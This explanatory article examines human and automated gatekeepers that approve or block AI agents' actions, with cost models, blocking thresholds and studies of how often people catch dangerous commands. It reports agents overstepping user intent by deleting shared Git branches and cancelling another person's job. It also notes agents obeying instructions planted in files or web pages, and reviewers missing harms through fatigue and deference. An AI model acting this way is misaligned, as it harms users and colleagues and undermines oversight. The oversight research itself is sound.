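# Gatekeepers for AI agents: when reviewing and blocking an agent's actions helps and when it backfires

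## What is a gatekeeper for an agent's actions?

A gatekeeper is a person, program or committee that reviews an action before it happens and can stop it. The agent proposes the action and would carry it out. Drug regulators have long been gatekeepers for pharmaceutical companies, and ethics boards for medical researchers. AI systems now run commands, send messages and spend money for their users, so the agent is often software, and its gatekeeper may be the user or a second AI model.

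A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". In the version-control system Git, a branch is a separate line of work on a project. Programmers keep some branches only on their own machines and share others through a server. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents this case, adapted from its incident log, as one that a reviewer should block. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

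The agent in this story was trying to help and went further than the user would have allowed. Anthropic lists other ways an agent can end up taking a dangerous action: it may misjudge what a command will affect, follow hostile instructions planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. The same remedy applies to all of them, because a gatekeeper can block an action whatever the cause.

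### The review loop

A language model can delete something only by writing a tool call, which is a request that names a tool and the details to use. Ordinary software around the model then runs the tool. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls this software the harness, and it mediates between the model's proposed action and the resulting change in the environment. Review happens after the proposal and before the change.

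LangChain's *human in the loop*, a manual page for a software toolkit for building agents, describes how this review works. After the model replies, but before any tool runs, the harness checks each tool call in the reply against a policy that lists the tools needing review. If a call needs review, the harness saves the state of the work and pauses, so the reviewer can answer at once or much later. The reviewer sees the tool's name, its arguments and a description. If the reviewer approves the call, the tool runs as the agent wrote it. If the reviewer rejects it, the tool does not run, and the model receives the refusal and the reviewer's reasons in place of the tool's result. The agent may then try another approach, ask the user what they meant, or give up.

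Most actions never reach a reviewer, and the policy determines which ones do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a policy with one set of rules that blocks some actions outright and another that lets low-risk actions through, while a person reviews the rest. It sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong. Singapore's technology regulator uses similar criteria. According to Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the regulator's framework lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. Under such a policy, the agent could list the branches freely, but the harness would hold the deletion for review.

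A reviewer's judgment depends heavily on what it can see. Google's Chrome browser has an agent that shops and fills in forms, and a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each step the agent proposes. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that the critic sees only a summary of the proposed action and none of the web page, so a malicious page cannot feed it instructions. This also gives the critic less context than the agent it checks. Someone reviewing the branch deletion from the request and the command alone could tell that the user never mentioned the server, but not whose unfinished work was on those branches.

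The designer also has to choose what happens when the gatekeeper gives no answer. In Claude Code, an action does not run without a verdict from the reviewing server, according to *permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for the product. Security engineers call this failing closed. A broken gatekeeper then blocks every action that needs its approval, which prevents unreviewed actions but also stops useful work.

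### Four outcomes

A proposed action is either harmful or not, and the gatekeeper either stops it or lets it through.

| | The action would do harm | The action is harmless or useful |
|---|---|---|
| **Gatekeeper stops it** | Harm stopped | Wrongful block |
| **Gatekeeper allows it** | Missed harm | Useful action allowed |

A missed harm (a false negative) is a harmful action that the gatekeeper lets through. A wrongful block (a false positive) is a harmless or useful action that it stops. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the gatekeeper stops. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful, which depends on the agent and its work, not on the gatekeeper.

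The base rate has a large effect on how a gatekeeper looks from the outside. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%. A gatekeeper with a catch rate of 90% stops 18 and misses 2. Suppose it also wrongly blocks just 1% of the 9,980 harmless actions, which makes about 100 wrongful blocks. It has now stopped some 118 actions, and about five in six of those stops were mistakes. Both error rates sound respectable, yet the user mostly meets the gatekeeper as a nuisance. (The numbers are invented; the arithmetic holds for any reviewer of rare harms.)

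A gatekeeper rarely knows for certain which column of the table applies, so it estimates the probability that an action is harmful and blocks the action if the estimate is above a set level, called the blocking threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more useful work. Anthropic reports this trade-off for its own reviewing model. Only a better reviewer or better information can reduce both missed harm and wrongly blocked work at the same time.

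Which column an action belongs in also depends on what the user authorised. If the user did want the branches on the server gone, the same command is useful and stopping it is a wrongful block. In another example from the same Anthropic post, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent searches a shared computing cluster, picks the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. Whether that is harmful depends on whose job it was. Measuring a catch rate therefore requires finding out what the user had authorised, which often nobody wrote down.

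### Veto, override and other powers

The simplest power is the veto, which lets the gatekeeper stop a proposed action but not choose what happens instead. Chrome's critic is close to a pure example because it only approves or rejects. The agent still decides what to propose. If it proposes deleting every old branch on the server, the gatekeeper can only allow or block that. Deleting only the local branches may be what everyone wants, but the agent would have to propose it.

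An override removes that limit, because the gatekeeper replaces the agent's action with another. LangChain's toolkit has an "edit" decision that lets the reviewer change the details of a call before it runs, for example by redirecting a command from the server to the user's machine. Overriding an action takes more knowledge than refusing it. LangChain also advises reviewers to edit sparingly, because a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times or do something unexpected.

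A request for changes falls between the two. The reviewer refuses the action and either explains why or says what would be acceptable ("show me the list first"), and the agent writes the new proposal. In Chrome, the critic sends feedback with its rejection, and the planning model uses that feedback to make another plan.

Escalation passes the decision from an agent or an automated reviewer to a person. It may happen immediately, because the case is unclear, or after repeated refusals. Anthropic set its reviewing model to escalate after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If no person is available, the program ends. This is a shutdown, which stops the agent rather than a single action. Casper and colleagues argue that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and that the agent should have no means of tampering with these controls. They cite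 Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems and provides for people to interrupt a system and to disregard, override or reverse its output.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes six responses besides allowing and denying: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. Narrowing means reducing the agent's permissions but letting it continue, and deferring means waiting until some condition holds. Tallam has tested only the core of the software, not the whole system with a working agent, so the list is better evidence of what designers want than of what works.

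### Before, during and after the action

Gatekeeping in the strict sense happens before the action. Monitoring happens during the work, when a person or program watches the agent and can interrupt it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated monitors that follow an agent's behaviour, flag anomalies, and halt the work or call a person. Auditing happens afterwards, when someone reviews the record of what the agent did and repairs what they can. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how engineers build these systems, treats approval before execution and review after it as separate patterns that designers can combine differently for each tool and task.

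The difference matters most for actions that nobody can undo. Partnership on AI's examples include making payments, deleting or overwriting data, and sending messages. A command to delete branches may finish in a second, and a monitor that raises the alarm after it starts can save only the branches the agent has not yet deleted. An auditor the next morning can establish what happened and tighten the rules, but the branches can be restored only if a colleague still has a copy. Only a reviewer who holds the command before it runs can keep all of them. A monitor can sometimes foresee an irreversible step and stop the agent before it, but the monitor is then acting as a gatekeeper for that step.

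Reviewing an action before it happens can still be too late. Zhu and Cai note that approval prompts sometimes appear after the meaningful decision has been made. For example, an agent might promise a seller the money and only then ask its user to confirm the payment.

Monitoring and audit can catch harm that some gatekeepers miss, because actions that are harmless individually can be harmful together. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and later send a message to an outside address, both of which it is permitted to do. A gatekeeper that judges each call without any memory of earlier ones will allow both. Someone who watches the whole session is more likely to notice that the message could leak the file.

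Engineers can also make more actions reversible, and actions they can reliably undo need no approval in advance. Claude Code's automatic mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, because version control keeps the earlier text. Casper and colleagues describe a Google Cloud proposal for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them all at once. These methods cannot take back money sent to a stranger or a secret that someone has already read.

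### Who does the reviewing

The user is the obvious gatekeeper, and until recently was the usual one. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most edits and commands and waits for the user's approval. The user knows better than anyone what they meant by "old branches". But users are busy and may develop approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a reviewer has to approve many mostly harmless actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts.

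A specialist, such as the engineer who runs the server, knows what a mass deletion would break but may not know what the user asked for. Committees are used when the stakes are high and there are few cases. For example, a regulator's panel of experts may spend months on one drug. Committees pool their members' knowledge, but they also need rules about voting and agendas that an individual reviewer does not.

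The newest kind of gatekeeper is a second AI model. Chrome's critic is one example, and Google Cloud calls it a "secure gatekeeper". In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in a mode where a separate model reviews actions in the user's place. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Many systems combine several gatekeepers, with fixed rules deciding the clear cases, a model deciding most of the rest, and a person deciding those the model refers to them.

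The colleagues whose work was on those branches have none of these roles. Zhu and Cai distinguish the person who delegates a task, the operator who approves or monitors it, and the people whom the result affects, and they argue that those affected need their own ways to object and get a remedy. A user who approves the deletion consents on their own behalf, so their approval as gatekeeper is weak evidence that anyone else consents.

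### What review costs

A gatekeeper can stop harmful actions, but it also has drawbacks for every other action. The most obvious are that the agent has to wait while the reviewer reads, and some useful work never gets done. Zhu and Cai observe that confirming every action can eliminate the benefit of delegating the task, and Partnership on AI warns that monitoring systems can cost about as much as running the agents.

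Blocking an action also prevents anyone from finding out what it would have done, which makes wrongful blocks hard to count and learn from. An agent that improves by trial and error loses a chance to learn from the result. In a group, members who expect a veto may stop making proposals, including ones that should be approved.

A gatekeeper's own incentives can also distort its decisions. When a reviewer approves a harmful action, the harm has a date, a victim and usually a record of who approved it, but few people complain about a wrongly blocked action because they never see the benefit they lost. A reviewer who is held responsible only for harms therefore has good reason to block too much. If the reviewer's pay or convenience depends on the work moving along, they have good reason to approve actions too easily.

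## When does blocking do more good than harm?

A gatekeeper is worth having when the harm it stops outweighs the useful work it blocks and the effort of reviewing. Combining these in a single formula shows how good a reviewer has to be for a given kind of work and which actions it should review.

### The net benefit of a review

Take one proposed action, and compare reviewing it with letting it run unreviewed. With probability p, the base rate, the action is harmful. The gatekeeper then stops it with probability h, its catch rate, and averts a harm of size H. On average this is worth p·h·H. With probability 1 − p the action is harmless, and the gatekeeper wrongly blocks it with probability f, at a loss of L. The review itself costs c whatever the verdict. Therefore:

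net benefit per action = p·h·H − (1 − p)·f·L − c

Missed harms do not count against the gatekeeper because they would have happened without it too. H, L and c need a common unit, such as money or hours of work. H includes only the harm that blocking prevents. If the agent reaches the same result with another command after half of the blocked actions, H is half as large.

Medical statisticians use almost the same formula to decide whether a diagnostic test is worth having. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) count the sick patients a test finds and subtract the unnecessary treatments, weighted by how bad an unnecessary treatment is compared with a missed disease. Dividing the formula above by H gives theirs. To account for the burden of testing, they ask how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect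 test to find one true case. By the same reasoning, a user who would review up to 500 actions to stop one harm is treating each review as one five-hundredth as bad as that harm.

### The best blocking threshold

Suppose the reviewer has examined an action and puts the probability of harm at q. Blocking it averts q·H on average and loses (1 − q)·L. Blocking is the better choice when the first is larger, which rearranges to:

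q > L / (H + L)

This blocking threshold is best for everyone affected as a group, but a gatekeeper who bears only some of the losses may prefer a different one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle that a machine classifier should choose the verdict with the lowest expected loss.

If the harm is 99 times as large as the loss from a wrongful block, the threshold for blocking is a 1/(99 + 1), or 1%, chance of harm. The reviewer should therefore block an action that is 98% likely to be fine. A correctly set gatekeeper can be wrong in most of its blocks, so a long list of wrongful blocks does not by itself prove that it is too strict.

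The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse one error is considered than the other. As Vickers and colleagues point out, a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 10% treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A gatekeeper that blocks only when harm is more likely than not treats a missed harm and an unnecessary block as equally bad, whether or not its designer meant that.

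A threshold is only useful if the reviewer's probabilities are roughly right. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing a model's predictions by ten. The model still ranks patients just as well, but a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and may decline a biopsy they need. A reviewer of agent actions could likewise rank the dangerous commands as the riskiest and still allow nearly all of them, because the probabilities it assigns are below the threshold for blocking.

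### Two reviewers compared

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. Reviewer A catches 14% of the harmful actions and blocks 3% of the harmless ones. Reviewer B catches 83% of the harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms stopped, out of 10 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Wrongful blocks, out of 9,990 | about 300 | about 40 |
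| Wrongful blocks per harm stopped | about 214 | about 5 |

Without counting the resources used for review, A is worthwhile only if one harm is more than about 214 times as bad as one wrongful block, while the threshold for B is about 5 times.

If the reviewer also spends ten seconds reading each action, 10,000 actions take about 28 hours. If a wrongful block wastes five minutes of the user's time, B's 40 wrongful blocks waste a little over three hours, far less than the reading takes. B then breaks even when a harm is about 45 times as bad as a wrongful block, which is equivalent to just under four hours of lost work. A's figure rises to about 450 times, or nearly 38 hours. Most of the time lost to a good human reviewer may therefore go to reading harmless actions and correctly approving them. A program with B's accuracy and a negligible running cost would stay close to the original figure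 of 5.

### Which actions deserve a review

So far every action has gone to the reviewer. Doctors, by contrast, order tests selectively. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease before testing, and a doctor should test only when the probability falls between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because the result would not justify changing course.

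For an agent's actions the three choices are to allow without review, to review, and to block outright. Comparing the net benefit of review with the other two options gives the limits:

- review beats allowing when p > (f·L + c) / (h·H + f·L)
- review beats blocking outright when p < ((1 − f)·L − c) / ((1 − h)·H + (1 − f)·L)

Let p be the probability that an action of a given type is harmful, before anyone has looked at the particular case. We again assume that a review takes ten seconds and a wrongful block loses five minutes, and that a harm is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block. Reviewer B is worth consulting when p is between about 0.05% and 5.4%, but Reviewer A only when p is between about 0.5% and 1.1%. Outside that range, A's verdict is too unreliable to improve on a fixed rule that always allows the action or always forbids it.

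### What moves the result

Severity and reversibility both affect H. A harm ten times as severe makes each catch worth ten times as much and lowers the blocking threshold by nearly the same factor. If an action can be undone, each catch is worth less and the threshold rises, because H shrinks to the effort of undoing the action plus any damage done before someone notices. That damage can be large. A wrong figure in a spreadsheet takes a second to correct, but a company may have based a budget on it before anyone spots it.

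Review is harder to justify when harm is rare. If harm becomes ten times rarer, the benefit of review falls tenfold, while the number of wrongful blocks and the reading time stay almost the same. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, a harm must be about 5 times as bad as a wrongful block for reviewer B to be worth using, not counting the resources spent on review. That threshold rises to about 48 times at one in 10,000 and about 480 times at one in 100,000. Rare harms can still justify review, but only if they are severe or the reviewer makes very few mistakes.

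L depends on what the agent does after a refusal. If it finds a harmless alternative in ten seconds each time, B's 40 wrongful blocks waste less than seven minutes in total. If each refusal ends a task and wastes two hours of work, the total is 80 hours. Designers can lower L without improving the reviewer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the software track which planned steps depend on one another. While an action awaits approval, the software would pause only the steps that need its result. After the reviewer decides, the software would recheck the paused steps before running them, since conditions may have changed.

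Review speed matters because an agent is blocked while it waits for an answer. In December 2025 a power failure darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis there, says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the blackout, and the requests came in faster than the company could answer them. Some of the delays added to the congestion. According to the SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

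Each check would have caused little delay on an ordinary day. The blackout raised c, because requests had to wait in a queue, and it raised L, because a waiting car holds up everyone behind it. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the incident an "operational management failure". A review system needs enough reviewers for its peak load, which may come when many agents meet the same unfamiliar situation at once.

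### Why reviewing everything can be worse

If a simple filter first picks out 100 of the 10,000 actions, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones, reviewer B can read those 100 in about 17 minutes and stop 6.6 harms. Reading the other 9,900 would stop only 1.7 more and take nearly 31 hours, including the time lost to wrongful blocks. That is about 18 and a half hours for each additional harm stopped. The average for full review is under four hours per harm, which hides how little B achieves by reading the actions the filter left out.

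This calculation treats actions as independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the possibility that an unreviewed mistake feeds into later unreviewed actions and makes them worse. Let a be the share of actions that run without review and m the expected harm from one of them before this effect. The expected cost per action is then:

c·(1 − a) + m·a·(1 + β·a)

The number β measures how strongly errors spread. When m exceeds c, the best policy in the model is to review everything, whether or not errors spread. When m is below c, the best policy is to review nothing if β is zero. If errors do spread, the best share to leave unreviewed is (c − m)/(2·β·m), provided that this is no more than 1. In the book's example of a low-stakes agent, where m is about a third of c, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. These results assume that review removes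 all harm and never blocks useful work, and the numbers are examples, not estimates from real agents.

Reviewing every action looks worse once the reviewer can tire. In the net-benefit formula, h then falls as the reviewer sees more actions, so each routine request lowers the chance of catching the next dangerous one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this fatigue with 125 actions of the kind a coding agent might propose. An automated guard gave each action a risk score and escalated the higher-scoring ones to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no errors for the first 25 reviews, then its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

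When the guard escalated every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. Escalating even fewer let more dangerous actions through again, because the guard itself allowed too many of them. Turan found the same pattern for reviewers who could manage 10 or 50 reviews before tiring.

The simulation shows that if fatigue is strong enough, sending a reviewer more actions lets more harm through, even if their time costs nothing. It cannot show that real reviewers behave this way, since Turan chose the fatigue curve and did not fit it to data from people. About two-thirds of the actions in the test also needed approval or blocking, far more than an ordinary agent would propose, so the 64% figure does not indicate how much a real system should escalate. Zhu and Cai also argue, without a model, that an operator who sees every tool call may miss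 the one that matters among hundreds. They add that existing systems do not establish the right threshold for involving a person, especially when one operator supervises many agents.

### Harms that a veto cannot stop

A gatekeeper can only respond to actions the agent proposes. If an agent monitoring a patient fails to raise an alarm, or an agent managing a website doesn't renew its security certificate, the gatekeeper has nothing to veto. The share of proposed actions that are harmful, p, may be zero even while the agent's failures to act do serious damage.

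A veto can add to the harm when inaction is dangerous. Penn Medicine describes a trial of an alert that made it very difficult for clinicians to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. After 57.2% of the alerts, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% in a control group. The ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the two drugs when they needed it, though none of them came to harm. The trial measured changes in prescribing, not bleeding, so it doesn't show whether the alert prevented more harm than it risked. For a patient who urgently needs both drugs, L may be larger than H, which would raise the blocking threshold above 50%.

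A gatekeeper that judges each step separately misses harm that builds up over many permitted steps. If an agent empties an account through forty purchases, each within its spending limit, no single purchase crosses the blocking threshold. To prevent this, the gatekeeper would need to review the running total, or the plan before the first purchase.

### Testing the usual rule

Designers and regulators often recommend reviewing only irreversible, high-impact actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and advises matching intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and complexity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is stricter and says irreversible actions should always require approval.

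The formula supports much of this, because irreversible, high-impact actions have a large H and, if they are few, reviewing them takes little time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would produce 80 reviews, or about 13 minutes of reading at ten seconds each. However, Anthropic's own model labelled each call separately, so the figure leaves out harm that several calls do together.

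Evidence from hospitals also favours selective review. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes a study in which Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals whose software warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital where the software sorted warnings by severity, compared with 34% at the hospital where it did not. With only two hospitals, other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

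The rule's main weakness is that it accounts for H but not p, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose an agent edits configuration files and gets one in five wrong, and each error takes ten minutes to fix. The rule would exempt these edits from review because they are reversible and minor, but reviewer B would save an average of about 100 seconds per edit and use up about 11. Now suppose the agent sends routine order confirmations, which are irreversible, and one in 100,000 causes a problem that takes up 100 hours of work. The rule would send them all to B, which would save an average of three seconds per message and use up about 11. A better test is whether p·h·H exceeds the time lost to review. Frequent small harms can justify review under this test even when rare large ones do not.

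Severity alone can be a poor guide to which alerts are useful, as data from another hospital show. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that the software had classed as very severe. Prescribers dismissed 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed dismissed alerts, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most dismissals were reasonable. A single pair of drug types produced about half of the alerts. The software ignored facts about the individual patient, so it often warned of severe interactions that were unlikely to hurt that patient.

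It can also be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives reading files and searching the web as examples of reversible actions that generally need no approval. But a web search sends the query to an outside company, and if it includes a client's name or a password, nobody can take it back. The command to delete the old Git branches doesn't show whether a colleague has a copy, so a filter that reads only the command can't determine whether the deletion is reversible.

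People may also disagree about an action's impact. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic one considered 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers might differ less or more, but a rule that depends on the word "high-impact" leaves whoever writes the filter to settle the disagreement. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* also says that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

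A reviewer can stop only the harmful actions that the filter holds for review. If the filter holds only half of them, even reviewer B, with a catch rate of 83%, stops just 41% of all harmful actions. A designer therefore needs to check a sample of the actions the filter lets through, as well as the ones it holds.

The Singapore Consensus proposes relaxing approval requirements once an agent has proven reliable. In the formula, a good record lowers the estimate of p. But to be 95% confident that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful, an observer needs to see about 3,000 harmless actions in a row. These must be the same kind of action under similar conditions, so 3,000 safe file edits provide little evidence about how an agent will handle its first bank transfer.

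## How often do people catch a dangerous action they are asked to approve?

Catch rates vary widely between experiments. In a large experiment with a coding agent, people stopped about one dangerous command in seven. In two smaller experiments, where sessions were short and harmful requests were common, groups stopped between about a third and three-quarters of the harmful requests.

### The 1,053-tester experiment

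In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review Claude Code's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and answered the agent's permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command could not run, because only the displayed text had changed.

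The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had blocked.

These counts also suggest that combining the two reviewers would add little. The automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. If a person had checked everything the automated reviewer allowed, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

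People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but that cannot explain most of the misses, since testers let through about five dangerous commands in six even early in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If people who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the decline reflects which testers got that far rather than fatigue.

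With so many testers, the sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the setting is a bigger worry. Anthropic was testing its own product and was about to make it the default. The testers had no files, customers or colleagues at risk, and they could reasonably assume nothing in a test environment would do real damage. Someone guarding their own work may read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. A clearly dangerous command should also be easier to spot than a subtle mistake.

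Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the automated reviewer wrongly blocked actions in the experiment. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous actions, so the catch rates alone cannot show which reviewer does more good.

Anthropic's data from real use partly addresses the objection that the testers had nothing to lose, because these users had their own work at stake. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. However,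 Anthropic did not assign users to either kind of review, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What the approval rate shows

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is weaker evidence than it seems about how carefully people review, because careful and careless reviewers would both approve most actions if most were harmless. For example, if 99.9% of an agent's actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

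People refuse only 3% of prompts, so they can hardly be wrongly blocking much more than 3% of the harmless ones. With a catch rate of 13.6%, the average user looks similar to the hypothetical Reviewer A of the previous section, who was worth consulting only when the risk of harm was in a narrow range around 1%. The comparison is rough because the 3% and 13.6% figures come from different people in different settings.

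Claude Code also asks users to approve plans, and users reject 39% of them, so they clearly don't accept everything it shows them. But the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that users ignore commands. A plan is in ordinary language and concerns the direction of the whole task, and a user may reject one just to adjust it. Most commands that follow from a good plan need no correction. A fair comparison of attention would require measuring how often users reject bad plans and how often they reject bad commands.

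Interviews with developers suggest how the two rates may be connected. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that experienced developers put considerable effort into drafting a plan with the agent, then tended to treat the plan as a faithful record of what the agent did. People who work this way would reject many plans but approve nearly every command, and they could easily miss a command that departed from the plan.

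Users' settings give clearer evidence that many do not want to review commands at all. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, so they were never asked and had no chance to catch the action.

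### Experiments in which people caught more

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading their bank transactions or announcing publicly that they were travelling. A group of 34 people who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and about 6% of the necessary ones.

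The group's answers varied widely by action. Only 21% approved the public announcement, but 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Approving the call may not have been a mistake, since many people would welcome it. Excluding the call, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them malicious. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt, with only a short description of the action, blocked 45% of the malicious requests.

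Both studies made the reviewer's job easier than it usually is. Each person judged at most 18 requests, and between 39% and 50% of the requests were harmful. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions such as "add travel insurance" instead of computer commands. Both studies' results are probably closer to the best people do with ordinary prompts than to the average.

### Why people approve harmful actions

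Approval fatigue combines at least two effects, and people also miss harmful actions for reasons that have little to do with fatigue. These causes call for different remedies, so they need separate explanations.

Habituation means that people respond less to something that keeps recurring. When the right answer to a prompt is almost always yes, people start to click before reading it. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent forms because the forms resembled familiar ones. Fewer prompts should help, and so should prompts whose appearance changes with the risk.

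Even someone who is still looking for a problem can miss it because problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered images for target objects and varied how often a target was there. They missed a much larger share of the targets when targets were rare, because they learned to give up sooner. A reviewer of an agent's actions has the same reason to stop reading early, since a quick "nothing wrong here" is nearly always correct. If the effect carries over from images to approval prompts, experiments with many harmful requests overstate the share that people would catch in ordinary use.

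Yan's study shows that rarity only partly explains why people approve harmful requests. In a second group, an AI model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the participant. Seven of those ten went beyond the user's request, so most of the requests people saw were harmful. Participants still approved 46% of the harmful ones, slightly more than in the group that reviewed all 18 actions.

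Another cause is that people defer to the agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people using manipulative websites themselves with people watching recordings of an agent do the same tasks. The 22 participants each did some tasks both ways. When watching, they could pause the recording, let it continue to show approval, or skip ahead to object. Watching the agent led to better results on 10 of the 16 manipulative designs, worse on 2 and the same on 4. The gains came largely from people stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But their attention narrowed to whatever the agent had chosen. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

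Deference is more dangerous when an attacker controls the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate for a post, with help from an agent that the researchers had secretly compromised. For example, a hidden note in a CV could make the agent favour that candidate. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong. Technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to what it produced. Nobody had asked the participants to look for attacks, so the figure measures how often people become suspicious unprompted more than how often they would catch an attack in a careful review.

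People also approve harmful actions because the prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 reports partly to prompts that users could not evaluate. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file, which the prompt doesn't show. More time or attention would not help a person judge such a request from the prompt alone.

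Finally, approving is the quickest way to get on with the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Some designers want permission systems to learn from users' past decisions. Such a system could treat hurried approvals as signs of trust and ask for approval even less often.

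Anthropic's experiment cannot separate these causes. Habituation and tiredness could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but they don't explain well why the rate started so low. Deference, haste or the artificial setting seem more likely reasons for that.

### People who check and still miss the fault

People miss faults even when they try hard to find them, so inattention is only part of the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people as each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In two others the code visibly failed, and in the last two it was correct. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Each participant decided when the code was ready to hand over, and so acted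 as a gatekeeper for finished work.

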